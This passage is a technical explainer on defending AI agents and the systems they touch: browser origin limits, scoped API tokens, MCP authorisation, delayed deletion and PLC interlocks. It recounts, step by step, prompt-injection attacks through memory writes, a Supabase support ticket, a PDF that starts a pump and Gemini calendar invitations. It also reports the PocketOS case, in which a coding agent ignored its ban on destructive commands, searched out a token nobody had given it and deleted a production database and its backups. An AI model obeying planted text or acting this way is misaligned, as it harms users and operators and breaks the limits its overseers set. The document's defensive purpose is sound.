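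The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) quotes LayerX as saying that harmful actions could follow "without tripping meaningful safeguards." In its own write-up, LayerX is more cautious and acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes showed a warning and might block an attempt. The company withheld the technical details, so outsiders can't tell which CSRF protection was missing or how reliably the attack worked. Hackread's *‘ChatGPT Tainted Memories’ Exploit Enables Command Injection in Atlas Browser* reports that a fix was still to come, and LayerX's account doesn't mention one.

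A token or a check of the Origin header should stop a forged request of this kind, but would not stop a memory write that the assistant makes itself after reading an attacker's text. Tenable also demonstrated such a write in ChatGPT. ChatGPT passed web pages to a separate model, SearchGPT, that had no access to the user's memories. That isolation failed because SearchGPT's answer became part of ChatGPT's conversation. Instructions in the answer led ChatGPT to save a memory telling it to leak private information in every later response.

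Trail of Bits recommends that agents get the user's confirmation before making lasting changes. Before saving a note to memory, the application could show the user its exact text. This interrupts the user more often, and people may approve notes without reading them. After an attack, the user has to find and delete the note it saved, because closing the conversation doesn't remove it.

### Logged-out browsing and limits by origin

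The simplest protection for the user's accounts is to give the agent a separate browser without the user's cookies, history or stored data. Even a fully misled agent then can't change the user's address at a shop, because it isn't logged in to the user's account. The agent can still repeat false information or leak what the user has typed in the conversation.

A logged-out agent can compare kettles, but it can't send an email or return a purchase from the user's account. Trail of Bits suggests asking the user to log in again inside the agent's browser when a task requires it. This takes time and puts each account the user opens there at risk again. Another option is a separate tool for each service, such as Gmail, but a general agent might need dozens of these tools and would still struggle with an unfamiliar site.

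Trail of Bits' longer-term proposal extends the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser keeps a list of the origins whose content has entered the conversation:

| Origins in the conversation | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | To any site |
| One | To that site only |
| Two or more | None |

The last rule is strict because nobody can tell which origin's text influenced the model. In the kettle example, the review site becomes the first origin on the list, so the browser blocks the agent's request to the shop. The rule would also block a user who wants to email a summary of a news article through Gmail. Web searches return text from many origins at once, so the proposal allows them only at the start of a conversation.

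The rule also does not stop an attack within one site. If the malicious review is on the shop's own website, the agent may still open the shop's account page and change the address. Trail of Bits says the design needs further research and has not published a test of it.

Google uses a less restrictive form of origin control called Agent Origin Sets. As Meng and colleagues describe it, the browser gives the agent either read-only or read-and-write access to particular origins. The news site could be read-only and Gmail writable, which would permit the summary. But the same write access to Gmail would let the agent delete every email as well as send one.

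### CELLMATE's policies on web requests

CELLMATE, which Meng and colleagues built as a Chrome extension, makes that distinction by checking the agent's web requests. A click at a particular point on the screen could mean anything, but the request it produces usually identifies the action. A site's developers publish an "agent sitemap" that gives the meaning of each important request. For a customer who asks an agent to check the status of an order, the shop's sitemap and the resulting policy might look like this:

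| Request | Meaning | Decision for this task |
|---|---|---|
| GET `/orders/*` | View an order | Allow |
| POST `/orders/*/cancel` | Cancel an order | Block |
| POST `/account/address` | Change the delivery address | Block |

Before the task begins, a language model predicts which sites the agent will need and selects the narrowest suitable set of ready-made policies. It receives only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so text on a web page can't influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, and the extension enforces it whatever the agent does later. In the Operator example, the task named only GitHub, so CELLMATE would block Hacker News whether the agent typed its address or reached it through a search.

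Policies can include conditions, such as a $50 limit per purchase. An agent could get around that limit by placing two $49 orders, so CELLMATE can also count requests and allow only one. If the price appears only on the page, the extension has to read it there and make sure it is current when the order goes out.

The team tested policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model chose exactly the right policies in at least 94% of tasks in every category. On the 32 shopping tasks that also needed values such as a price limit, the models got everything right 81% to 97% of the time. Some errors only stopped the agent from finishing the task, but others gave it more access than it needed, which the user would have to notice in the confirmation window.

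To test enforcement, the team wrote 12 scripts that acted like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The user's task required only reading and writing issues, but the scripts tried actions such as deleting projects, stealing access tokens and adding an attacker's login key. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks, and that result doesn't depend on how well a model resists injection. Every attack needed an action that the policy prohibited, so the test shows that the extension enforces its rules, but not that the rules cover every harmful action.

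The checks made a series of page loads take 7% to 15% longer, depending on the size of the sitemap. With 300 entries, the series took 16.0 seconds instead of 13.9. This delay is small for an agent that already spends much of its time waiting for a model.

CELLMATE's larger drawback is that each site's developers, or a trusted third party, have to write a sitemap and update it when the site changes. The researchers wrote 51 entries by hand for GitLab. CELLMATE adds no protection against dangerous requests that a sitemap omits, such as an old link that deletes a record on GET. It also doesn't interpret WebSockets, continuous connections that many sites use for live updates. Users have to name the sites in their request, because CELLMATE rejects requests like "purchase a coffee maker" as too vague.

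CELLMATE doesn't track where the data in a permitted request came from. An agent allowed to comment on a public GitLab issue could still post a comment containing a secret it had read earlier in the task.

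## API tokens and permissions

Many agents skip the browser and call a service's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the service accepts from other programs. The calling program usually identifies itself with an API token, a long secret string that it sends with every request. API tokens have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model produces. A request to cancel an order might look like this:

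```
POST /orders/48213/cancel
Host: api.shop.example
Authorization: Bearer (API token)
```

Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it. When a model sends a request to cancel an order, the server can check that the token is genuine and current, that it permits cancellations and that the order exists. The token's permissions matter more than the reason for the request, because the server can't tell whether the customer wanted the cancellation, the model made a mistake or an attacker's text prompted it.

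### Token scope

The easiest arrangement is to give the shop's assistant one token for the whole order service, valid until somebody revokes it. Alternatively, the shop can issue a new token each time a customer opens the chat, with contents like these:

```json
{
  "sub": "customer-5",
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1791374400
}
```

The fields identify the customer, the service that should accept the token, the permitted operations and the expiry time (here noon UTC on 7 October 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970). The issuing server signs the contents, so changing them makes the token invalid. The application attaches the token to requests itself and keeps it out of the model's input.

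| Event | Service-wide token | Token for one customer, read-only, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests another customer's order | Service returns it | Service refuses |
| Courier's note leads the model to request a refund | Service pays it | Service refuses |
| Thief finds the token in a log the next day | Thief has full access | Token has expired |
| Model looks up the wrong one of the customer's own orders | Service returns it | Service returns it |

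The first refusal depends on the order service comparing the order's owner with the customer named in the token. Many services omit that comparison.

### Missing ownership checks

Security engineers call a missing ownership check an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. An attacker can exploit the flaw on an ordinary website by changing a number in the web address, or through a chatbot by asking for another user's data.

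The public chatbot described by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, which leaked customers' details, had this flaw. When someone asked for the "digital address" on an order, it gave the buyer's email address. After further questions, it gave the street and city, and then the shipping details of several orders at once.

Each order number consisted of fixed letters and six digits, so there were at most a million. The chatbot had no rate limit, so an attacker trying one per second could test them all in under 12 days.

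Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian class these questions as prompt injection, but the model hardly needed misleading. Its job was to look up orders, and the lookup gave it no way to distinguish the buyer from a stranger. A more cautious model might have refused some wordings, but then it might also have refused the real buyer. The fix belongs in the function:

```python
def get_order(order_id, customer_id):   # customer_id comes from the login
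    order = find_order(order_id)
    if order is None or order.customer_id != customer_id:
        return "No such order"
    return order
```

The function returns the same response whether an order doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, so an attacker can't use it to find out which order numbers exist. Visitors who haven't logged in have no `customer_id`. The shop can ask them to log in, or send the details only to the email address already on the order. Random order numbers would make guessing harder, but they wouldn't stop someone who read a number off a parcel label from looking up the order.

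### The Supabase demonstration

A database can have sound ownership checks and still leak if the agent uses an account that is exempt from them. The security company General Analysis demonstrated this in 2025 with Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases. A developer had connected Cursor, an AI coding assistant, to a customer-support database through Supabase's MCP server. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out who could do what:

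| Party | Database role | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, including the attacker | `anon` | Create their own tickets and messages |
| Support employee | Limited support role | Read and answer tickets, but not sensitive tables |
| Cursor, for the developer | `service_role` | Run any query on any table |

Row-level security restricted the customers. The `service_role` account bypasses it by design.

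The attacker filed a ticket containing instructions for the assistant, Cursor, to read a private table called `integration_tokens` and add its contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker could see them. Cursor read these instructions when the developer asked it to list the latest tickets. Every query was within the permissions of the account that sent it.

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes this as a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Most such attacks need several MCP servers, but here one server provided all three. Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, which would have blocked this attack because the data left through a database write. Read-only mode would not prevent a leak if the agent also had a tool for sending web requests. Developers should also make the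 database account itself read-only, because Datadog Security Labs found that a query could escape the read-only mode of one PostgreSQL MCP server.

Supabase conceded in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards could expose data, but said that no customer had reported such a leak. It also denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, while acknowledging that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. Both statements are accurate, but row-level security does not protect a developer who uses an account exempt from it.

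Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings against following any commands inside them, and had tested the warnings on weaker models. It had also tried classifiers to detect dangerous text. Supabase said these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and its main advice is now to keep agents away from production data, the live data of a working business. The company also planned more limited tokens, which one of its engineers said on Hacker News would let developers choose which services a model could reach and whether it could read or write. The engineer complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages.

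Giving Cursor a credential with only the support employee's rights would have stopped the attack, even if the model had followed every instruction in the ticket. Cursor could still have listed the tickets, but the database would have blocked it from reading `integration_tokens`.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database with no attacker involved. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

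In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing. It found that some credentials didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk that holds a database. It searched for an API token for Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove domain names. The agent used it to delete the production volume and the attached backups in a single request, with no confirmation step.

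The newest backup that Crane could restore himself was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane helped the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like the explanation from Replit's agent, this is generated text and weak evidence of the cause. There is better evidence that the token had excessive permissions, because the hosting company confirms it.

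Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so the API treated it like any request from a command-line program or an automated deployment. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and it recovered the data. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane later confirmed the recovery.

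Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about what Railway's tokens could do. Crane writes that every token had unrestricted access and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, as well as access through OAuth. He   writes that customers can limit project tokens further to one environment. Crane's token covered the whole account, though Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice of scope clear.

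Both may be partly right. Project tokens are limited in where they work, but Abdelwahab mentions no limit on which operations they allow. Crane presumably needed access to production to manage its domain names, so even a token limited to production might have been able to delete the volume. A token that permitted only domain changes would have prevented the deletion.

Railway's dashboard let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API didn't. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had used the same API call and deleted the wrong one of two conflicting volumes. The customer's post, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), mentions no AI agent. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

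Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, on the blog of the database tool maker Prisma, that such losses are failures of tools and not really of agents. The PocketOS case supports this view, but the agent also searched for a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Better tools would have limited the damage but would not have corrected that behaviour.

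Railway now encourages developers to connect agents through its own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach. An agent can misuse any tool that changes something, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

### MCP's authorisation rules

MCP's rules for access build on OAuth. The Model Context Protocol specification distinguishes the client, the MCP server and an authorisation server, which logs the user in and issues tokens. A connection works as follows:

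1. The MCP server directs the client to its authorisation server.
2. The client requests access, naming the MCP server it wants to use and the scopes it needs.
3. The user logs in and approves the request.
4. The authorisation server gives the client a token, which the client sends with each request to the MCP server.
5. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and intended for it.

The June 2025 edition, Model Context Protocol (2025), already required clients to name the intended server in both the authorisation request and the token request. Suppose the shop's assistant connects to the order server and to an outside parcel-tracking server. A dishonest tracking company could try the token it receives on the order server, but the order server should reject it because it names a different recipient. According to the specification, this protection also depends on the authorisation server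 supporting it.

MCP also forbids token passthrough. Zuplo, which sells software for managing APIs, defines this as accepting a token without checking its intended recipient and then forwarding it to another service. If the tracking server forwarded the assistant's token to a courier's API, the courier couldn't tell the assistant and the tracking server apart in its logs or apply different limits to them. The tracking server must get its own token for the courier's API.

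A long task may need permissions that nobody foresaw. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, the July 2026 revision clarifies how a client can request more permissions during a task while keeping the scopes it requested earlier. If the assistant starts with permission to read orders and later gains permission to cancel them, it can then hold both, and a courier's note it reads afterward could trigger a cancellation. The developer can reduce this risk by discarding the wider token as soon as the requested cancellation is complete.

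The revision also describes how clients can request refresh tokens, which they exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. Refresh tokens are useful for a task that runs overnight, but a thief who obtains a usable one can keep renewing access after the original access token expires.

The rules leave out many servers. Authorisation is optional, and Model Context Protocol (2025), the November edition, says that servers running as local programs should take their credentials from the environment (the settings they receive at startup). A local server with a permanent, unrestricted key can therefore comply. The rules also don't apply when an agent bypasses MCP, as PocketOS's agent did by calling Railway's API directly.

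It is unclear how many deployed servers follow the rules that do apply. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, says that naming the intended server in requests and checking that each arriving token was meant for the server receiving it are both required but "still widely omitted". "Widely" could mean a fifth of servers or nearly all of them, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem. A developer can test a particular server by checking that it rejects a token meant for another server.

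### Consent for each client

An MCP server that connects to another service can become a confused deputy even if it checks every token. For example, if an MCP server gives AI applications access to people's calendars, the calendar service treats the server as a single application, whichever client is using it.

1. A user connects through an honest client and approves the MCP server's access. The calendar service stores a cookie recording the approval.
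2. An attacker introduces their own client to the MCP server, with a return address that they control, and sends the user a link that starts a connection.
3. The calendar service recognises the MCP server and the cookie, so it skips the consent page.
4. The MCP server completes the connection and sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can read the user's calendar.

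The user approved the MCP server once, but never the attacker's client. A `state` value doesn't stop the attack, because the user's own browser carries out the whole exchange and the value matches.

MCP therefore requires a server in this position to get the user's consent for each client before contacting the other service. The consent page should show the client's name and return address, and the address must exactly match the registered one. According to WorkOS, clients under the July 2026 revision are meant to identify themselves through a document at a web address instead of registering automatically. The server can display information from this document, but an attacker can publish one too.

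### Delayed deletion

A token with the right scope can still authorize a mistaken request, so an API should also limit how much damage one request can do. Delayed deletion, or soft deletion, hides the data immediately but erases it only after a set period. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the dashboard's 48-hour period now also applied to the API. Abdelwahab says that Railway delays the deletion of backups as well.

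The length of the delay matters. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday, and a company closed for the weekend might not notice such a loss within 48 hours. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day delay that covers both the dashboard and the API, with permissions that control who can delete or restore each type of item. But users can also empty the trash immediately, and so could an agent with that permission.

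Restoring deleted data doesn't reverse every effect. When someone deletes a Roboflow project, the service cancels any training jobs in progress, and restoring the project doesn't recover the lost time. Delayed deletion also can't recall a sent email or keep private data secret once an attacker has read it, as in the Supabase demonstration.

### Dry runs and separate tokens

A dry run returns the effects of a request without carrying it out. For a volume deletion, the API might return:

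```json
{
  "plan": "p-7731",
  "action": "delete_volume",
  "environment": "production",
  "used_by": "customer database",
  "backups_deleted": 14
}
```

To carry out the plan, the program sends a second request with the plan's identifier, and the server refuses if the volume or its use has changed since the plan was made. If PocketOS's agent did assume that the volume belonged to staging, the plan would have shown otherwise. A model may ignore this, so the program that runs its tool calls should check the plan against fixed limits, for instance by rejecting any deletion in production.

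Railway's staged changes work similarly. The dashboard collects proposed changes and shows the differences, and the changes take effect only when someone deploys them. Abdelwahab says Railway's built-in agent stages all destructive operations for the user to review. However, in an unverified complaint, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer johanstivenrengifo says that agent deleted a database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error.

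If the same token can both propose and approve a deletion, an agent can complete both steps itself. Crane calls for a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and for tokens that customers can limit by operation, environment and resource. A company like PocketOS could divide its permissions this way:

| Token | Who holds it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Deployment script | Add and remove domain names |
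| Staging | Coding agent | Change or delete anything in staging |
| Deletion plans | Maintenance program | Propose a deletion in production |
| Deletion approval | Operations staff | Approve a proposed deletion |

The division works only if the coding agent can't read the other tokens. On a developer's laptop, an agent that can search every file may find all four, so the company should keep the approval token on a system that the agent can't access.

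## Commands to industrial equipment

Developers are connecting models to pumps, heaters and valves, often through the same kind of tool call that an online shop uses. A hosting company can keep a deleted database for 48 hours in case the customer wants it back, but nobody can reverse a pumping mistake this way, because the liquid has already moved by the time someone notices.

### From the control room to the pump

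Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for computers that monitor or change a physical process. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment such as pumps, valves and motors. SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition, is the software through which operators watch and command PLCs. Starting a pump typically involves both:

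1. An operator clicks "Start" next to the pump on a SCADA screen.
2. SCADA sends the PLC a message that changes a value in its memory from 0 to 1. Engineers call a named value of this kind a tag.
3. The PLC's program reads the tag and the sensors. If its conditions for starting hold, it switches on an output.
4. The output closes a switch that supplies power to the pump's motor.

The PLC repeats the third step continuously, usually many times a second. Engineers call the PLC's program control logic. The standard languages for writing it include ladder diagrams and structured text, according to Qasim, Ayub and colleagues in *Attacking the IEC-61131 Logic Engine in Programmable Logic Controllers*. The program may include an interlock, a rule that blocks an action while conditions are unsafe. For example, an interlock can keep the pump from starting while the inlet valve is closed, because some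 pumps break if they run dry.

A model usually supplies the new value at the second step, either through SCADA or by writing it directly to the PLC. A schema can confirm that the value is 0 or 1, but the control logic is normally the first component that checks the valve. If the engineers never wrote an interlock for that check, the pump starts regardless of the valve's position.

### Why a PLC obeys a Modbus write

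Many plants still send such messages over Modbus, a protocol that dates from 1979. A request to change one value contains little more than this:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1 | The device that should respond |
| Function | 6 | Write one register |
| Register | 12 | The place in the device's memory |
| Value | 500 | The new contents |

A register holds a whole number from 0 to 65,535. To record fractions of a degree, the engineers in this example store temperatures in tenths of a degree, so 500 means 50.0 °C. Because the message doesn't include the unit, whoever writes to the register has to know the scale.

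The request also has no field for a password, a signature or the sender's identity, so a PLC that accepts writes to register 12 will accept any well-formed request that reaches it. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* explains that the designers of older industrial protocols aimed for reliability and uptime, and that in many plants anyone on the network can issue commands without authentication. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists insecure protocols among the ways attackers inject malicious commands.

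Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades. In February 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on why so few plants use them. CISA found, as quoted by MeriTalk, that many owners still rely on protocols without basic authentication or integrity checks.

An order service can reject a refund request from an assistant whose API token is read-only, but a PLC on plain Modbus can't distinguish an assistant from the SCADA system, so it can't give them different permissions. Limits on the assistant's writes must instead be enforced in the program that sends them, in the network between that program and the PLC, or in the PLC's own logic.

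*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 paper, describes OPC UA, a newer standard, as a uniform interface between PLCs and higher-level systems. OPC UA can require a login and encrypt the connection. Like an API token, a login keeps out unauthorized users but doesn't stop a misled assistant that has access from sending unintended commands.

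### Giving a model access to machine controls

*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes a simple design in which the model has three tools (read, write and adjust) for the values on an OPC UA server. The developer's Python functions handle the connection, while the model interprets the operator's request and chooses the function and its arguments. If an operator asked for the oven to be "a bit warmer", the model would have to decide how many degrees to add.

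In this design, the model's standing instructions contain the machine's variable names, addresses and data types, and can also contain login credentials for the server. Credentials in a model's input can leak through its output, so keeping them in the Python functions is safer.

OPC UA servers can also offer methods, which are named functions that a machine carries out itself. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) connects models to such methods through MCP. When a model calls a method such as "fill one bottle", the machine's program sets the order of valve movements. The model can therefore make fewer kinds of mistakes than if it wrote to each valve, though it can still call the method at the wrong moment.

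In *IndustriConnect*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) present a broader set of connectors, a prototype with MCP servers for ten industrial protocols. They tested three: Modbus, OPC UA and MQTT with Sparkplug B. MQTT passes messages through a central program called a broker, and Sparkplug B is a format for industrial data sent over MQTT. The Modbus server alone offers 17 tools, including ones that write many registers at once.

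The prototype has several guards against unwanted writes. An administrator can disable writing for a whole server with a configuration switch, and the server then answers write requests with a structured refusal that a model can interpret. The server also validates addresses and, for Modbus, checks that each value fits in a register. Without this check, software could drop the excess bits and turn 70,000 into 4,464. The check would still allow 65,535, which a heater's PLC would read as 6,553.5 °C if the register stores tenths of a degree.

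| Test | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 480 | All succeeded, including the expected refusals with writing disabled |
| Deliberate faults, such as a value of 70,000 | 210 | All returned a structured error |
| Simultaneous requests, rapid requests and interruptions | 120 | All ten MQTT runs with a restart failed to reconnect in time |
| Recovery after a restart, with a longer wait | 60 | All three protocols could reconnect |

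The MQTT failures came from a reconnection timer that sometimes takes more than a second. That delay could matter for a command to stop a pump, though it hardly matters for a status report.

These tests did not use a language model. The team ran fixed sequences of tool calls against simulated devices on the same computer. The results show that the connectors translate and refuse requests correctly, but they do not measure how often a model would send a bad request. The team also left out OPC UA methods because the simulated versions weren't reliable enough.

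Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype still keeps no audit log and runs every call with the same privileges, because the configuration setting that allows writes doesn't identify the user. They recommend permissions for each tool, a record of every write, an authenticated connection to the equipment and human approval for safety-critical writes.

### PLC programs written by a model

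A model can also write control logic for an engineer to load into the PLC. This leaves time for checks that a direct write doesn't allow:

| | Direct write | New PLC program |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Almost at once | When someone loads it |
| Possible checks | Limits on the value, approval | Code review, compilation, simulation |
| Lasts | Until the next write | Until someone replaces the program |
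| Existing interlocks | Still apply | May disappear with the old program |

The last row is why a bad program can be worse than a bad write. If a model writes 1 to the pump's start tag while the valve is closed, an interlock in the control logic can block the command. If the model rewrites the control logic and leaves out the interlock, the next operator who clicks "Start" while the valve is closed will run the pump dry, perhaps months later.

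A compiler won't catch the missing interlock, because the program is valid without it. A simulation will reveal it only if the simulated plant includes the valve and someone tests the pump with the valve closed. An engineer who knows the plant may notice if the program is short enough to read carefully.

*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) divides an assistant's access into four levels. The assistant gives advice in text at the first level and displays code on request at the second. The engineer starts the compiler and receives its error messages at the third level, and explicitly confirms that the program should go to the PLC at the fourth. The demonstration ran on a small sorting machine that pushes coloured metal discs onto a conveyor belt. Its light sensors distinguish chrome, red and black discs by how much light they reflect, so a wrong threshold would misplace discs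 but do little other harm. A chemical plant would need a simulation between the third and fourth levels.

### A pump tag in a PDF

*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, a July 2025 blog post by the pseudonymous veganmosfet, showed how an email attachment could start a pump. The test connected Anthropic's Claude desktop application to an open-source MCP server for WinCC, Siemens's SCADA software. The server let the model read and write tags. The test used a simple mock-up of WinCC with no plant connected.

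The attachment was a PDF that appeared to be a request for a salary review. It also contained a sentence in tiny white letters on a white background, partly encoded so that it didn't look like an instruction. When the user asked for a summary, the model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote one and then called the tool that set the pump's tag to "true". The application didn't ask for permission because the user had already clicked "always accept", which the post attributes to fatigue with repeated requests.

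The post presents all this as a story in which the pump starts during the wrong phase of production and damages several machines, but that damage is fictional. The demonstration used a single model that has since been superseded, and the post doesn't say how many attempts it took.

Even so, the arrangement it tested is plausible. An engineer who uses one assistant for both email and SCADA gives anyone who can email them a possible route to the plant. Willison's "lethal trifecta" includes a way to send data out, but veganmosfet points out that this attack didn't need one, since the harm was the write itself. A filter on outgoing data would therefore not have stopped it.

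The post recommends read-only access by default and explicit confirmation of every action. Using two separate assistants would also work, but the engineer could no longer ask either one to compare an emailed maintenance report with live readings. The pump was never supposed to run in that phase, so an interlock in the PLC would have protected the fictional machines without any change to the assistant.

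### Windows and a boiler in a smart home

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) ran a stronger test, using real devices and a product with many users. They attacked Google's Gemini assistant through calendar invitations and used it to open an apartment's windows, switch on its boiler and turn on its lights.

Gemini has a main model, the orchestrator, that plans the work and starts specialised agents for calendars, email and home devices. As a safeguard, one agent can't start another, and each keeps its own input private. But the calendar agent has to report event titles to the orchestrator, and an attacker can write the title of an invitation. The attack proceeded in two stages:

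1. The user asked about upcoming events. The calendar agent returned the attacker's title, which contained instructions to wait.
2. The user thanked Gemini. The orchestrator then followed the instructions and started the home agent, which operated the device.

The delay got around the safeguard because the orchestrator itself started the home agent in a later turn, after the user's polite reply triggered the command to open the window.

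The researchers used only their own accounts and devices. They recorded videos of 14 attack scenarios but gave no success rates, so the study shows that the attacks were possible but not how reliable they were. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk on their own scale. They rated the safety impact of opening a window as severe, because a burglar could climb in, and the impact of starting the boiler as moderate. A domestic boiler normally has its own thermostat, and a command to switch the boiler on doesn't disable it.

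Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and then added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers to detect prompt injection. It called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although Nassi and colleagues had filmed the attacks on its live product. They estimate that the defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

### Harm in working plants

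There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a misled or mistaken language model harming a working industrial plant. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because companies don't always publish the causes of accidents, and if a protocol doesn't identify the sender, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a write command came from a model or an operator.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that over six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. In August 2026 American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens PLCs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned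 of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*. Limits on a plant's own assistant would not affect those scripts, because the attackers are the ones using the model, whereas the model in the pump demonstration belonged to the victim.

In a recent attack on an Israeli food producer, an intruder used ordinary commands to switch refrigeration valves to manual control and hold them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that sending a write command to a controller has been easy for years, but few attackers know which valve positions will wreck a compressor.

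That scarcity protects plants from most attackers, but a plant's own assistant may weaken the protection. To be useful, the assistant needs the tag names and a description of what they control. An attacker who can only insert text in a document could then ask for an outcome and rely on the model to find the right valve. No published test has measured how well this works on a real plant.

A model can also do damage while carrying out a legitimate request. In September 2026 the security company Forescout described a laboratory session in which researchers asked an agent to develop and test programs on a PLC. One program wrote to part of the device's permanent storage, and the PLC never worked again. A backup of the agent's files would not have repaired the hardware. Forescout considers a wrong action by an authorised agent a more immediate risk than an agent that decides by itself to attack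 a controller, though this one case doesn't show how common such errors are.

AI agents can also cause harm by failing to act. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* reports a test in which the Swedish research institute RISE had AI agents monitor a simulated timber kiln, diagnose faults and request actions within fixed limits. The humidity sensor gradually began to give false readings. None of the models noticed, and the simulated timber was ruined without an alarm. The limits on the agents' requests did not help because the fault was in the data they received. A second humidity sensor, with an ordinary alarm that sounded when the two disagreed, might have caught the fault.

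### A heater with two dangerous requests

Limits do help when the model sends a bad value. Suppose a food factory keeps sauce in a tank at 50 °C while it fills jars. Between batches, staff empty the tank and clean it at 68 °C. The heater's permitted range of 40 to 70 °C covers both jobs. The tank is now in its filling phase, with a setpoint of 50 °C.

An assistant sends two mistaken requests. In the first, to set 60 °C, it writes 600 into a tool that expects whole degrees, because it has read that the PLC stores tenths of a degree. In the second, it requests 68 because it takes the temperature from the cleaning instructions.

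| Check | Request for 600 °C | Request for 68 °C |
|---|---|---|
| The value is a number | Pass | Pass |
| The value fits in a register (as 6,000 or 680) | Pass | Pass |
| The value is between 40 and 70 °C | Fail | Pass |
| The change is no more than 5 °C | Fail | Fail |
| The value is no more than 55 °C during filling | Fail | Fail |

A range check stops the first request but not the second, because 68 °C is a normal temperature for this heater at another time. To stop the second, the factory needs a limit on how fast the setpoint can change or an interlock that depends on the phase.

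The rate limit is easier to add because it needs only the old value and the new one, but it may only slow the model down. If the factory allows a change of 5 °C every ten minutes, the assistant can write 55, 60, 65 and then 68, and reach its target half an hour after the first write. An operator might notice in that time. A second limit on the total change, say 10 °C per shift, would hold the setpoint at 60, which is still too hot for filling. Both limits also interfere with legitimate cleaning, which requires raising the temperature by 18 °C.

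The interlock avoids that delay by allowing 68 °C when the tank is being cleaned and refusing it during filling. In structured text, the PLC's program could include:

```
IF Filling THEN
    MaxSetpoint := 55.0;
ELSE
    MaxSetpoint := 70.0;
END_IF;

IF Requested >= 40.0 AND Requested <= MaxSetpoint THEN
    Setpoint := Requested;
ELSIF Setpoint > MaxSetpoint THEN
    Setpoint := 50.0;
END_IF;

Requested := Setpoint;
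```

The PLC runs these lines on every cycle, so they also apply when the phase changes. If filling begins while the setpoint is still 68 from cleaning, the program lowers it to 50. The last line discards a refused request. Without it, a request for 68 made during filling would stay in memory and unexpectedly take effect as soon as filling ended.

The program rejects 600 and keeps the old setpoint. Some software instead changes an excessive value to the nearest limit, which would have turned 600 into 70, a temperature nobody had requested and one that would spoil the sauce. As with other tool errors, the model may keep trying values until one is accepted, so a second rejection should trigger an alarm that calls a person.

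`Filling` has to come from something the model can't change, such as a switch on the filling valve. If `Filling` is an ordinary tag the assistant can write, a misled model can set it to "false" first. The assistant also must not be able to write to `Setpoint` directly, since that would skip the check. Rules in automatic control logic may also stop applying when somebody switches equipment to manual, as the intruder did with the refrigeration valves.

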